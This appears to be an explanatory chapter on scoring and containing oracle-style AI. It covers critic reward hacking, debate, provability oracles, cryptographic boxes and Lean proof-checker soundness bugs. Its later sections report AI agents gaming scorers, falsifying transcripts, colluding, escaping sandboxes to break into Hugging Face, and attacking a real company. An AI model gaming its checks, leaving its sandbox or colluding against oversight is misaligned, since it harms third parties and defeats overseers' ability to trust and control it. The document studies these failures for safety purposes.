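In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic, a model that compares two answers and explains its choice. Critics often choose correctly for bad reasons. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique 26 percent of the time when it picked the right answer. The researchers therefore also rewarded the critic when its critique resembled one a person had written about the same answers, and used another model to measure the resemblance.

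The researchers first measured recall, the share of the person's points that the critic also made. The critic learned to make too many points, which raised its reward but made it worse on benchmarks. A critic that makes 30 points, including all 3 of the person's, has a recall of 100 percent. The researchers switched to the F1 score, which also accounts for the share of the critic's points that match and would be only 18 percent in this example. After long training, the critic began to repeat identical points, and its reward rose while it chose the right answer less often. The researchers then told the similarity model to check for repetition first.

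### Can a judge learn from a deceiver?

Designers can also look for a judge's mistakes and train it on them. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with school maths problems. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions in two roles. In the helpful role it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced a smaller model, the verifier, and in the sneaky role it earned reward for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. The researchers then trained a new verifier on solutions from earlier rounds and repeated the process.

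The verifier became harder to fool with each round. The researchers then trained new provers to attack it. Some could defeat a verifier a thousandth of their size until the fourth round. After the first round, none defeated a verifier a hundredth of their size within 8,000 training steps. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model similar to itself.

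The helpful prover's solutions also became easier for people to check in 45 seconds. But it solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct, a drop in performance that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

The method needs problems with known answers, because someone has to decide which convincing solutions are wrong. An oracle's designers could train a verifier on old questions, but they would then rely on it to stay robust on questions nobody has answered. Kirchner and colleagues also acknowledge that they tried only a few kinds of attack.

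### Debate

In debate, two models expose each other's mistakes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that both models answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and only the winner earns reward. The proposed judge is a person, though a model trained to predict human verdicts could judge most debates. After training, users can read an answer without holding a debate.

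An example with prime numbers shows why this could help a weak judge. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below a million, one more than the true number. Bob asks her to split the total between the lower and upper halves of the range. Her two numbers must add up to 78,499, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, and Alice splits it again. After about 20 splits, they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

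Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they require. A judge that can only check a given solution in a reasonable time can handle problems in the class NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can handle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to inspect very little of the debate. The number of bits it inspects grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds at most a constant number of bits.

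Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only". Debate depends on their claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say only experiments can settle whether this holds in a given setting. If Bob were much worse than Alice at counting primes, he couldn't tell which half was wrong. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) therefore object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful. Even equal ability may not be enough, since a dishonest debater can construct an argument whose flaw is very hard to find. And even when the dishonest debater faces a capable and honest opponent, the judge has to decide the last disputed point correctly.

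Experiments with debate have given mixed results. In an early experiment by Irving and colleagues, two agents took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a simple classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent, but the pixels were always genuine, so neither agent could invent evidence. Google DeepMind's review *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that many later experiments used reading comprehension, where the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. Without that advantage, debate did not do significantly better than asking the weak judge directly. The review also cites the idea that debate helps only if the judge has a minimum level of ability.

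### One prover instead of two

Chen and colleagues replace the second debater with questions from the judge. Their work, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, builds on interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. Most such proofs cover only calculations with fully defined steps. Chen and colleagues extend them to calculations that also consult an outside source, such as human judgement or a database.

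One version requires that the result stay the same if a small share of the source's answers change. For example, a contract might have 10,000 passages that each need a human judgement, and a final verdict that changes only if more than 1 percent of those judgements change. A model supplies all 10,000 judgements, and people check 500 at random. Falsifying 100 or fewer wouldn't change the verdict, and if the model falsified more, the chance that people would find none of them is below 0.7 percent. The actual protocol also makes the model prove that it asked the right questions and combined the answers correctly.

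Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and a verdict shouldn't depend on a few of them. But a single ruinous clause can make a contract unacceptable. The verdict then depends on one judgement in 10,000, and 500 random checks would have only a 5 percent chance of including it. Earlier work proved that, for much the same reason, no interactive proof of this kind can cover all calculations.

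Another version needs only one query to the outside source, but that source must take the form of a low-degree polynomial. Designers can convert a database into this form, but there is no obvious way to convert human judgement. In both versions the judge no longer needs an honest second model, but someone has to specify the whole calculation in advance, and the answers the judge checks must be sound.

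### Scoring an oracle by the similarity of texts

The similarity scorer in Dai's contest entry compares the oracle's prediction with forum posts that people write without seeing the prediction. The posts give the scorer an independent label, which most judge models lack.

Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that such a label helps a lot, though they tested only 49 critiques. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged whether a critique was sound 73 percent of the time when it assessed the critique directly, and 92 percent when it compared the critique's main points with a person's. GPT-5 mini improved from 49 to 86 percent.

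Several of the weaknesses don't apply to such a scorer. It doesn't choose between two answers, so it can't favour one because of its position. It also doesn't have to decide what is true, so a persuasive but false argument won't raise the oracle's score unless people would write the same one. The null model's success is weak evidence against this kind of scorer, because its judges compared answers to open-ended questions and had no independent text to match them against.

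The empty answers are more worrying, because the judges that Zhao and colleagues fooled had the correct answer. Hiding the question would be easy in Dai's design, but that helped much less in general reasoning than in arithmetic, and forum posts are closer to general reasoning. Wang and colleagues' critic is the closest parallel. An oracle could fill its prediction with every argument that a popular post might contain, or repeat the most likely one. Predicting posts is also hard, so honest attempts would seldom score well, and Lyu and colleagues saw models exploit their judges under those conditions. A score with many levels might reduce this pressure, because partly correct predictions would get some credit.

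Designers could avoid the similarity model by scoring the probability that the oracle gives to each word of the real post. Language models already learn from text this way. The scorer would never read anything the oracle had written, so no string could fool it. The logarithm of the probability is also a proper scoring rule. But much of the score would depend on the author's exact wording, which matters far less to people who want the ideas.

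## Is a proof checker a scorer that cannot be fooled?

A scorer that compares texts can be wrong about whether two passages express the same idea, and training can find those errors. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so it doesn't need to compare meanings, and a persuasive style doesn't help. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer normally does the checking because there are so many steps. Guaranteed safe AI and some much older ideas for boxed AI rely on checkers of this kind.

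### An oracle that outputs one bit

Eliezer Yudkowsky presented the strictest design as a conversation between Alice, who thinks oracles are safe, and Bob, who doubts it. Alice proposes putting the oracle in a sealed chamber on the Moon, then limiting its answers to a few bits, and Bob finds a problem each time. For example, if people ask which of two plans is better, even a one-bit answer could steer them towards disaster.

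Alice's last proposal is the Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle, named after a short list of axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all ordinary mathematics. People choose a theorem in advance, and the AI writes a proof of it from these axioms. A verifier outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't. Thermite then destroys the verifier and the proof, so nobody reads anything the AI wrote.

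Bob agrees that a proof checker might work. If the verifier makes no mistakes, even a superintelligence can't get a score of 1 for a theorem that has no proof. It can only choose whether to hand over a proof that it could write. This gives it some influence if people ask many questions, because an oracle that could prove 20 theorems has about a million ways to choose which ones to prove. It could also send a signal by choosing when to answer, which people can prevent by releasing the result at a fixed time. However, they can't easily tell whether an oracle that outputs 0 was unable or unwilling to find a proof.

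Bob's main objection is that the oracle is useless. Alice suggests asking it whether there is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. Bob asks how that would save the world. He says the hard part of AI safety research is working out which theorems to prove. An oracle that suggested theorems would be more useful, but its suggestions would give it many more ways to influence people.

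Alice's example is no longer an open question. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that it is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a popular system for writing and checking formal proofs, and that it has no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Lean's foundations differ from Alice's axioms, and Hales notes that translating between them can require extra axioms, so the proof settles a slightly different question from hers.

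A provability oracle would have output one bit and deleted the 17 million lines. That bit would have been useful, since many published theorems assume the hypothesis is true. But mathematicians also want the new ideas in the proof, and those would have been lost.

### Problems with answers that are easy to check

The same gate works for any problem whose solutions a program can check quickly, which is the class NP mentioned earlier in the discussion of debate. Finding the prime factors of a very large number can be extremely hard, but a computer can multiply them almost instantly to check the answer. A box could release the factors once a checker had confirmed them. It could also release a software design if the design came with a proof that it met a precise specification.

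A number has only one set of prime factors, so the AI has no choice about what a correct answer contains, but many practical problems have more than one solution. If a million timetables meet a railway's requirements, the AI can send a message of about 20 bits through its choice of timetable.

Designers could accept only the solution that comes first in alphabetical order. The checker would then have to confirm that no earlier solution exists, which is usually much harder than checking the solution itself. Interactive proofs could confirm this in theory. People could recover the first solution one digit at a time, starting by asking whether any solution begins with 0. A solution of 30 binary digits would take 30 questions. The AI could still refuse to answer any of them, but it couldn't choose which solution people got.

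None of this helps if the problem is badly specified. A timetable can meet every written requirement and still leave no time to clean the trains.

### Christiano's cryptographic box

Paul Christiano wanted to secure the box itself as well as its output channel. A computer gives off heat and radio waves while it runs, and a superintelligence might find a way to use them. *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (Christiano, 2010) proposed running the AI under fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run a program on encrypted data without decrypting it.

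As a toy example, suppose the secret key is 7 and encryption multiplies every number by it, so 3 and 4 become 21 and 28. Someone without the key can add these to get 49, and the person with the key can divide by 7 to recover the correct sum, 3 + 4 = 7. A real scheme supports any calculation, not just addition, and hides the data far better than this one, which is easy to break.

In Christiano's design, people run the encrypted AI, which writes an encrypted output, and then destroy the AI. A checking program that he calls the arbiter then examines the output, also under encryption. People decrypt the arbiter's one-bit verdict and, if it is negative, nothing else. In his main example, the AI must write a new AI that the arbiter can certify as friendly, meaning it will act in people's interests. If the new AI passes, people run it under encryption and decrypt only its message.

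Encryption is meant to contain the hidden AI because any detectable effect the AI had on the world would let observers distinguish it from a harmless encrypted program, which would break the encryption. This argument depends on an unproved assumption that a certain problem about lattices (regular grids of points) is too hard to solve in practice. Christiano acknowledged that the known encryption schemes were very slow and that the secret key might leak as radiation from the machine that uses it.

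Readers worried more about the arbiter, and Christiano agreed that the friendliness test was the weak point. Yudkowsky thought it very unlikely that people could prove that a mind built by a hostile superintelligence was friendly before they could build a friendly one themselves. Another reader pointed out that the AI can send millions of bits to the arbiter and might corrupt it, even though people receive only one bit.

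Christiano's answer was to keep the arbiter simple enough to prove it works. For example, it could check whether the AI has found a short program that correctly predicts some physical data. The AI also no longer exists when the arbiter runs, so it can't react to what the arbiter does. But an arbiter this simple can't certify a friendly AI, which was the original purpose. One reader thought even human experts might fail at that, because "the problem isn't proving the theorems, it's choosing the axioms."

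Even a perfect arbiter can't force the AI to cooperate. In a sequel, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (Christiano, 2010), the AI is a genie that hates humanity and can speak only through a filter. People can do whatever they like to its messages, but the genie decides what to send.

### How a small kernel concentrates trust

Modern proof checkers put Christiano's advice about simplicity into practice. A person or an AI can use any method to find a proof in Lean, including large and unreliable programs. Lean then breaks the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each one. For example, if the proof has already established *A* and "if *A*, then *B*", the kernel accepts *B*. A bug in the programs used to search for a proof may prevent Lean from finding one, but it shouldn't make the kernel accept a bad proof.

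Someone checking whether the proof is valid therefore has to trust the kernel, but not the author. This matters more now that AI can write proofs too long for anyone to read. According to Hales, Anthropic's system wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

Because a proof checker relies on its kernel, a single soundness bug, meaning a fault that lets the kernel accept a falsehood, can make the checker useless against an opponent who knows about it. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so if the kernel accepts one proof that 0 = 1, a short additional argument turns it into a "proof" of any theorem. A judge model that is wrong about 1 percent of answers doesn't fail this completely.

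Designers of proof checkers used to worry mainly about honest mistakes. In *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, Paulson (2022) imagined a contractor who cuts corners when verifying an operating system and hides it by tampering with how formulas appear on the screen. Protecting a checker against such a person would require all the techniques of security engineering, which Paulson said "smacks of paranoia". Anyone who uses a proof checker to guard a boxed AI has to assume an opponent at least as determined as the contractor.

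An attack on a checker can be reward gaming or reward tampering. It is gaming if the kernel runs as designed but a flaw in its rules lets a false proof through, and tampering if code that comes with the proof changes the kernel while it runs. Tampering is a concern in Lean because compiling a Lean file can run arbitrary code. When Anthropic asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the files in a sandbox before trying to compile them.

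### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A kernel confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The statement is that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample.

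This mistake is fairly harmless, because a sound kernel won't accept a proof of a false statement. A statement that is accidentally too easy is worse, because the AI can prove it and everyone may then believe the original problem has been solved.

A Lean expert can spot the fault in a two-line statement, but some statements depend on far more code. Buzzard describes a version of the Hodge conjecture, a major open problem in geometry, that relied on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib, Lean's carefully reviewed library of mathematics. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of an important kind of algebraic structure. The statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate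 definitions carefully.

He considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that the statement is correct. That is reasonable if the likely problem is an honest mistake, because a wrong definition would often make such a complicated theorem false. The proof is much weaker evidence if an AI writes both the definitions and the proof, since the AI could choose definitions that make the theorem easy to prove.

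People can also read more into a formal proof than its authors claimed. In October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in about 38 cases, or 13 percent, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper.

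An oracle's designers should therefore write the statement to be proved themselves before the AI runs, using only definitions that people have checked. They could do this for the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib already contains a statement of it that experts have vetted. This would be much harder for a claim like "this program will never harm anyone".

### Misleading software around the kernel

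People rarely look at a kernel directly, and instead see a tick that other software puts on a screen. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes how the security company Trail of Bits produced a very short "proof" of the theorem that received Lean's usual tick marks. The kernel was sound, but the proof relied on the result of some compiled code, which Lean accepted on trust. That code gave a different answer from Lean's logical definition of the same operation. This produced a contradiction, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

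Anyone could have caught this by running a standard command that lists a proof's assumptions. Besides Lean's three usual axioms, the list included one that amounted to trusting the compiler. Someone who looked only at whether the proof passed would have missed it.

Verified programs also depend on software that nobody has verified. sambowne and Spindler (2026) discuss lean-zip, a compression program with a Lean proof of correctness that AI agents wrote. A tester used Claude to run it on unusual inputs and found two bugs after 105 million runs. Both were outside the verified code. One was in a part that had no specification, and the other was in the software that runs Lean programs. The proof was valid for everything it covered, but a boxed AI could attack the rest.

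### Kernel bugs found in 2026

For many years, people found very few soundness bugs in Lean. That changed in 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. The Lean developer Joachim Breitner describes a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel, other Lean checkers and other proof assistants in *Riemann con leche* (2026).

On July 22, 2026, the Lean project fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes (2026), an attacker could exploit it only by running malicious code in the same process as the kernel, and such an attacker already had simpler ways to get a bad proof accepted.

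The next case, which was more serious, involved the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda, the main outside checker. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan traced the disproof to a bug in the kernel and reduced it to a small proof of an obviously false statement.

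Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the bug was reported and released a patched version the same day. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by the Tildes user skybrian, quotes Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, who describes the fault as a programming mistake, not a hole in Lean's logic. De Moura expected more such cases because AIs are very good at exploiting these bugs.

In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson said that many proof assistants besides Lean, including Isabelle, had contained soundness bugs, and that somebody might find another one the next day.

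The Collatz case shows that an AI can help a person defeat two checkers with one proof, but it is poor evidence that an AI would do so without being asked. The release notes credit Kumar with discovering the bug, and he seems to have published the disproof partly to promote his company, which uses a different checker. Breitner says he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean's bugs unless someone told it to, only publicity stunts that made it look that way.

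That may change if developers train models on theorems that are too hard for them. If a model is rewarded for every proof the checker accepts but has almost no chance of finding a real one, attacking the kernel has a higher expected reward, even if the attack is unlikely to succeed. The counterfactual oracle has the same problem on hard questions.

### Do several checkers solve the problem?

One remedy is to require several checkers to accept a proof. If two checkers each miss 1 percent of bad proofs and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 0.01 percent. This helps a lot with honest mistakes, but less with an AI that can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.01 percent chance of success, an AI that submitted 10,000 bad proofs would have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one past both checkers.

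Checkers can also share mistakes. Suppose 0.1 percent of bad proofs exploit a flaw that both checkers inherited from the same design, and each checker independently misses another 0.9 percent. Together they miss about 0.11 percent, which is 11 times what they would miss if all their errors were independent. This is a realistic worry because the July bug also affected lean4lean, another Lean checker, whose developers had adapted the relevant part from the official kernel.

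Nanoda didn't have that bug. De Moura explains that it checked the part of the proof that the kernel failed to check, but wrongly accepted it because of an unrelated bug. One proof can therefore exploit a different bug in each checker, even if the checkers have no bug in common. An average miss rate doesn't measure this danger. The designers need to know whether there is an invalid proof that every checker accepts, and whether the AI can find it.

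Readers of Christiano's post argued about this in 2010. One suggested that if each of two arbiters had a 50 percent chance of containing an exploitable flaw, the AI would have only a 25 percent chance of being able to fool both. An attack on one might even crash the other, which would alert people. Another replied that nobody could know the arbiters were different enough to multiply the probabilities. The Collatz case supports both readers. The attacker did need two bugs, and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof, because its developers had fixed their bug about a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. But the two bugs could be combined, and the model that helped may have read the public report of the nanoda bug, although Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence.

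Lean's release notes advise anyone who might face malicious proofs to also keep the outside checker up to date. Using an outside checker is better than running Lean's kernel more carefully. In June 2026, the Lean project launched Comparator, a tool that runs a submitted proof in a sandbox, exports it and checks it again. This protects against malicious code in the proof's source files, but not against bugs in the kernel that rechecks the exported proof. The Lean project confirms that some of the bugs fixed in 2026 could get past Comparator when people didn't also use an outside checker.

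A checker that has been proved correct offers stronger protection. Breitner had thought from the start that this was the real solution, and he created one such checker, con-leche, shortly before Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A formal proof, based on set theory, shows that con-leche can never accept a false theorem. This rules out programming mistakes like those in July and addresses the fear that Lean's logic is inconsistent. People still have to trust set theory, whatever checked that proof, and the computer con-leche runs on.

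The Lean and Mathlib communities used all of these defences on Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they certified it within a day. They isolated Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. They then ran Lean's kernel, two verified checkers and several others on an export of the proof that contained no executable code. Dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines and produced the same export.

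*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), by the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. The checker Nanoda verified the whole export in under 28 minutes. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, although Claude had also helped to produce the proof. Claude's involvement in both matters little when dozens of other people can repeat the work. But if only one team guards a boxed AI, letting the AI run the checker on its own work would remove the independence that the check is meant to provide.

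### A bet on expert review

In September 2026, two specialists in formal methods bet $256 on whether a false proof could survive expert review. One of them, who also works in security, wins if, within a year, someone publishes a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it but take at least 48 hours to find the flaw. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement.

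The security specialist argues that companies have strong financial reasons to train models on formal proofs, and that such training regularly produces models that cheat. Models are improving quickly, and a model could easily hide a small exploit in a very long proof. An attack might not involve Lean's rules at all, since attackers have corrupted computer memory by exploiting the physics of the chips.

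The other specialist, who writes software that extends Lean, also expects more bugs and more cheating, but he doubts that a false proof would fool experts for two days. They can extract the proof as a file that can't run code and examine it with many tools, and an exploit that gets past one tool usually looks strange in another. Code that interferes with Lean also tends to need distinctive commands that people can search for. He admits that he has paid less attention to misleading statements, and Buzzard's examples suggest that experts might struggle most with those.

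The Collatz disproof wouldn't clearly have settled the bet. Someone identified the bug three days after publication, but those three days include any time before experts began to look. People also had good reason to suspect a sudden answer to such a famous problem. A dull technical theorem about a program's safety might attract far less attention.

The terms of the bet also leave out the worst case, which is a flaw that nobody finds. The security specialist could then lose the bet while a false proof remained in use.

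Experts can review a proof only if people keep it. If a provability oracle had used Lean's kernel and the old version of nanoda on July 25, it would have output a 1 for the negation of the Collatz conjecture and then destroyed the proof that allowed Gopinathan to find the bug.

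## What has happened when models were scored inside real sandboxes?

Breitner knew of no AI agent that had attacked Lean unprompted, but agents have attacked other scorers without being prompted to during tests of what a model can do. Many of these tests run in a sandbox, a computer environment with little or no access to other systems. Sandboxed tests are the closest thing in practice to a boxed AI with an automatic scorer.

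In June 2025, METR reported that models were exploiting its scoring code. One model, asked to make a program run faster, instead looked up the correct answer that the scorer had already calculated. That tampering stayed inside the test environment, but in July 2026, agents left a sandbox and broke into another company's systems, in large part because of the score.

### The ExploitGym test

OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, on a benchmark of 898 tasks based on real security flaws. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw and an input that triggers it (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, *ExploitGym*, 2026). The agent must build an attack that uses the flaw to run code without permission. The target holds a flag, a secret string that only a successful attack should reveal, and the agent submits the flag as proof.

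The benchmark checks the flag by comparing two strings, but a correct flag doesn't show how the agent got it. The agent may have used an easier flaw or copied a published attack, so a judge model also reads the record of its work and decides whether the agent used the intended flaw. An attempt must pass both checks. The best model in the paper, Claude Mythos Preview, solved 157 tasks, with two hours allowed for each.

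OpenAI ran the test without the judge, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They concluded that any agent that submitted the right string would have passed. The agents, however, had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a judge to review their transcripts.

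Many tasks also had no honest solution. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets can't be attacked through the specified flaw. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model in its tests.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI meant the agents to work separately. On July 8, some of them began leaving messages for one another on an internal service they all used to install software. About 1,200 agents eventually joined in and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.

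Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the *Brief independent investigation*, says that within four hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking the target. This would have been enough for a perfect score. But they thought the judge would look for the first place the flag appeared in a transcript and disqualify any agent that hadn't captured it properly. They called an agent that had already seen its flag "poisoned".

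They spent the next few days trying to fool this judge. Some tried to replace their targets with easier ones or to falsify their transcripts, which Everitt and colleagues would call input tampering. Others tried to interfere with the scoring program. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified part of the record, always in small tests. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true if those logs differ from the transcripts METR received.

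About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for records of earlier test runs, which might contain solutions or show how the scorer worked. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four of its private code repositories. They also took private files from CyberGym, a benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. None of this had given them a general way past the scorer by July 13, the last day METR examined.

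### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI staff saw the first warning signs about six weeks before the attack. These are the main dates in its own account and METR's.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Agents in training start leaving notes for one another on the shared service |
| About May 26 | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the notes, and cases of forbidden internet access |
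| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| July 4–5 | The agents' heavy traffic brings the service down; staff find that agents had taken control of it, and take it offline |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume after repairs |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then cuts off their access |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it |
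| July 19 | An alert tells OpenAI about unusual activity in its own systems |
| July 20–21 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and announces it publicly |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. The alert that led OpenAI to discover what had happened came six days after the attack ended and concerned a different set of actions. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signs could have led to a faster response. It also says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents hadn't understood why the messages between agents mattered.

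The repairs in early July closed particular routes out of the sandbox but left the unsolvable tasks in place, so the agents in the next round had the same reason to look for another route.

### Did the agents want solutions or the scorer?

OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR puts more emphasis on their efforts to learn about the scorer. It classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour for new arrivals. Of these, 97 aimed to get information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 aimed to get solutions or records of other runs. The main aim was to understand the scorer for about 60 of them and to get solutions or records for about 30.

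If the agents were only looking for solutions, developers could remove much of the temptation by keeping solutions off any system an agent might reach. That wouldn't be enough if the agents were trying to understand the scorer, because they might attack any system with information about it.

METR's interpretation fits better with the fact that many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. But the two motives overlap, since a record of another run could serve either purpose. METR also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to classify the reasoning, and didn't have time to check the results carefully.

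The agents' own scores don't explain everything they did. Some risked failing their tasks so that others could learn how the scorer worked. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated when others asked it to end its run early for such an experiment, then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that cared only about its own episode might have had little to lose by then, but it would also have had nothing to gain. The counterfactual oracle is supposed to have no interest in other episodes, but these agents acted as if they cared about them. This may be because OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate with other agents.

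Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting people, and none that tried to do so.

### How the two weaknesses compounded

The counterfactual oracle's motive to tamper is strongest on hard questions. In the extreme case of an impossible task, an honest attempt earns nothing, so any chance of fooling the scorer is worth taking. OpenAI's figures fit this well. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, 93 percent came from the 198 that no model had solved. On average, each of these came up about 47 times as often as each of the other tasks.

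Armstrong and O'Rourke's worst case assumes that escape brings the highest reward. ExploitGym shows one way this can come about. The outside world was useful to the agents as a source of information about the scorer, so they had a reason to leave the box even if they didn't value freedom or power for its own sake. Flaws in the box let them leave, and once outside, they could look for ways to attack the scorer that they would never have found inside.

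The size of the test made this more likely, because OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If each of 20,000 agents had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, there would be an 86 percent chance that at least one would find it. The agents could also exchange messages, so hundreds of others could then use what one agent found.

Training had already rewarded similar behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the hidden original, copied it and received a positive reward. OpenAI found that cheating and forbidden probing of infrastructure became more common during training that contributed to the research model. A scorer that checks only the result can therefore train a model to look outside its box before anyone tests it.

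A stricter scorer might not have prevented the attack. The agents already had flags that the real scorer would have accepted, but they kept going because they expected a stricter one. If they had known there was no judge, many would probably have submitted their flags and stopped. The test results would have been worthless, but Hugging Face might not have been attacked. Adding a judge blocks the easiest way to cheat, which gives an agent with no honest way to succeed a reason to try something more drastic. The agents responded to the scorer they expected, as in Wei Dai's example of a hostile party that takes over the reward.

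### Cheating in the UK's cybersecurity tests

Tests by the UK's AISI show how often models try smaller shortcuts. AISI asks models to find a flag in a simulated environment and sets rules about what they may attack. An action counts as cheating if it takes a shortcut to the goal by breaking the rules or going outside the task's scope. Nobody prompted the models to cheat. The table gives the rates from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* (2026). The approximate counts are based on Constantin's report that each model had 475 runs.

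| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 60 | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 54 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 43 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 37 | 7.8% |

That is about 261 of 2,375 runs, or one in nine. If the runs were independent, the margin of error for each rate would be two to three percentage points. The difference between the first and last models is therefore probably real, but the differences between adjacent models may not be. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and its cheating rate, and thinks the details of training matter more.

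These figures count attempts, most of which did not involve tampering. Models often searched the internet for solutions or attacked systems other than the target, including the one they were running on. NIST had also found models looking up answers to such challenges online. But some models probed the evaluation software to see whether it would reveal the solution, which is closer to what the ExploitGym agents did.

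AISI used a judge model to find the cheating, and the judge probably missed some cases. Reading the models' reasoning wouldn't have caught every case either. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the action in 87 percent of its cheating cases, and the reasoning showed no sign of anything unauthorised in 40 percent of Sol's cases.

The most serious case again involved an impossible task, this time because AISI had misconfigured it. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and failed. AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

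### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases and described what it found in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A fourth incident came to light in August, which brought the total to seven runs. In all seven, Claude had to find a flag in a fictional company's systems. The prompts set no limits on where Claude could look and said that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet.

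| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, in four runs | Recognised that the company was real, but continued |
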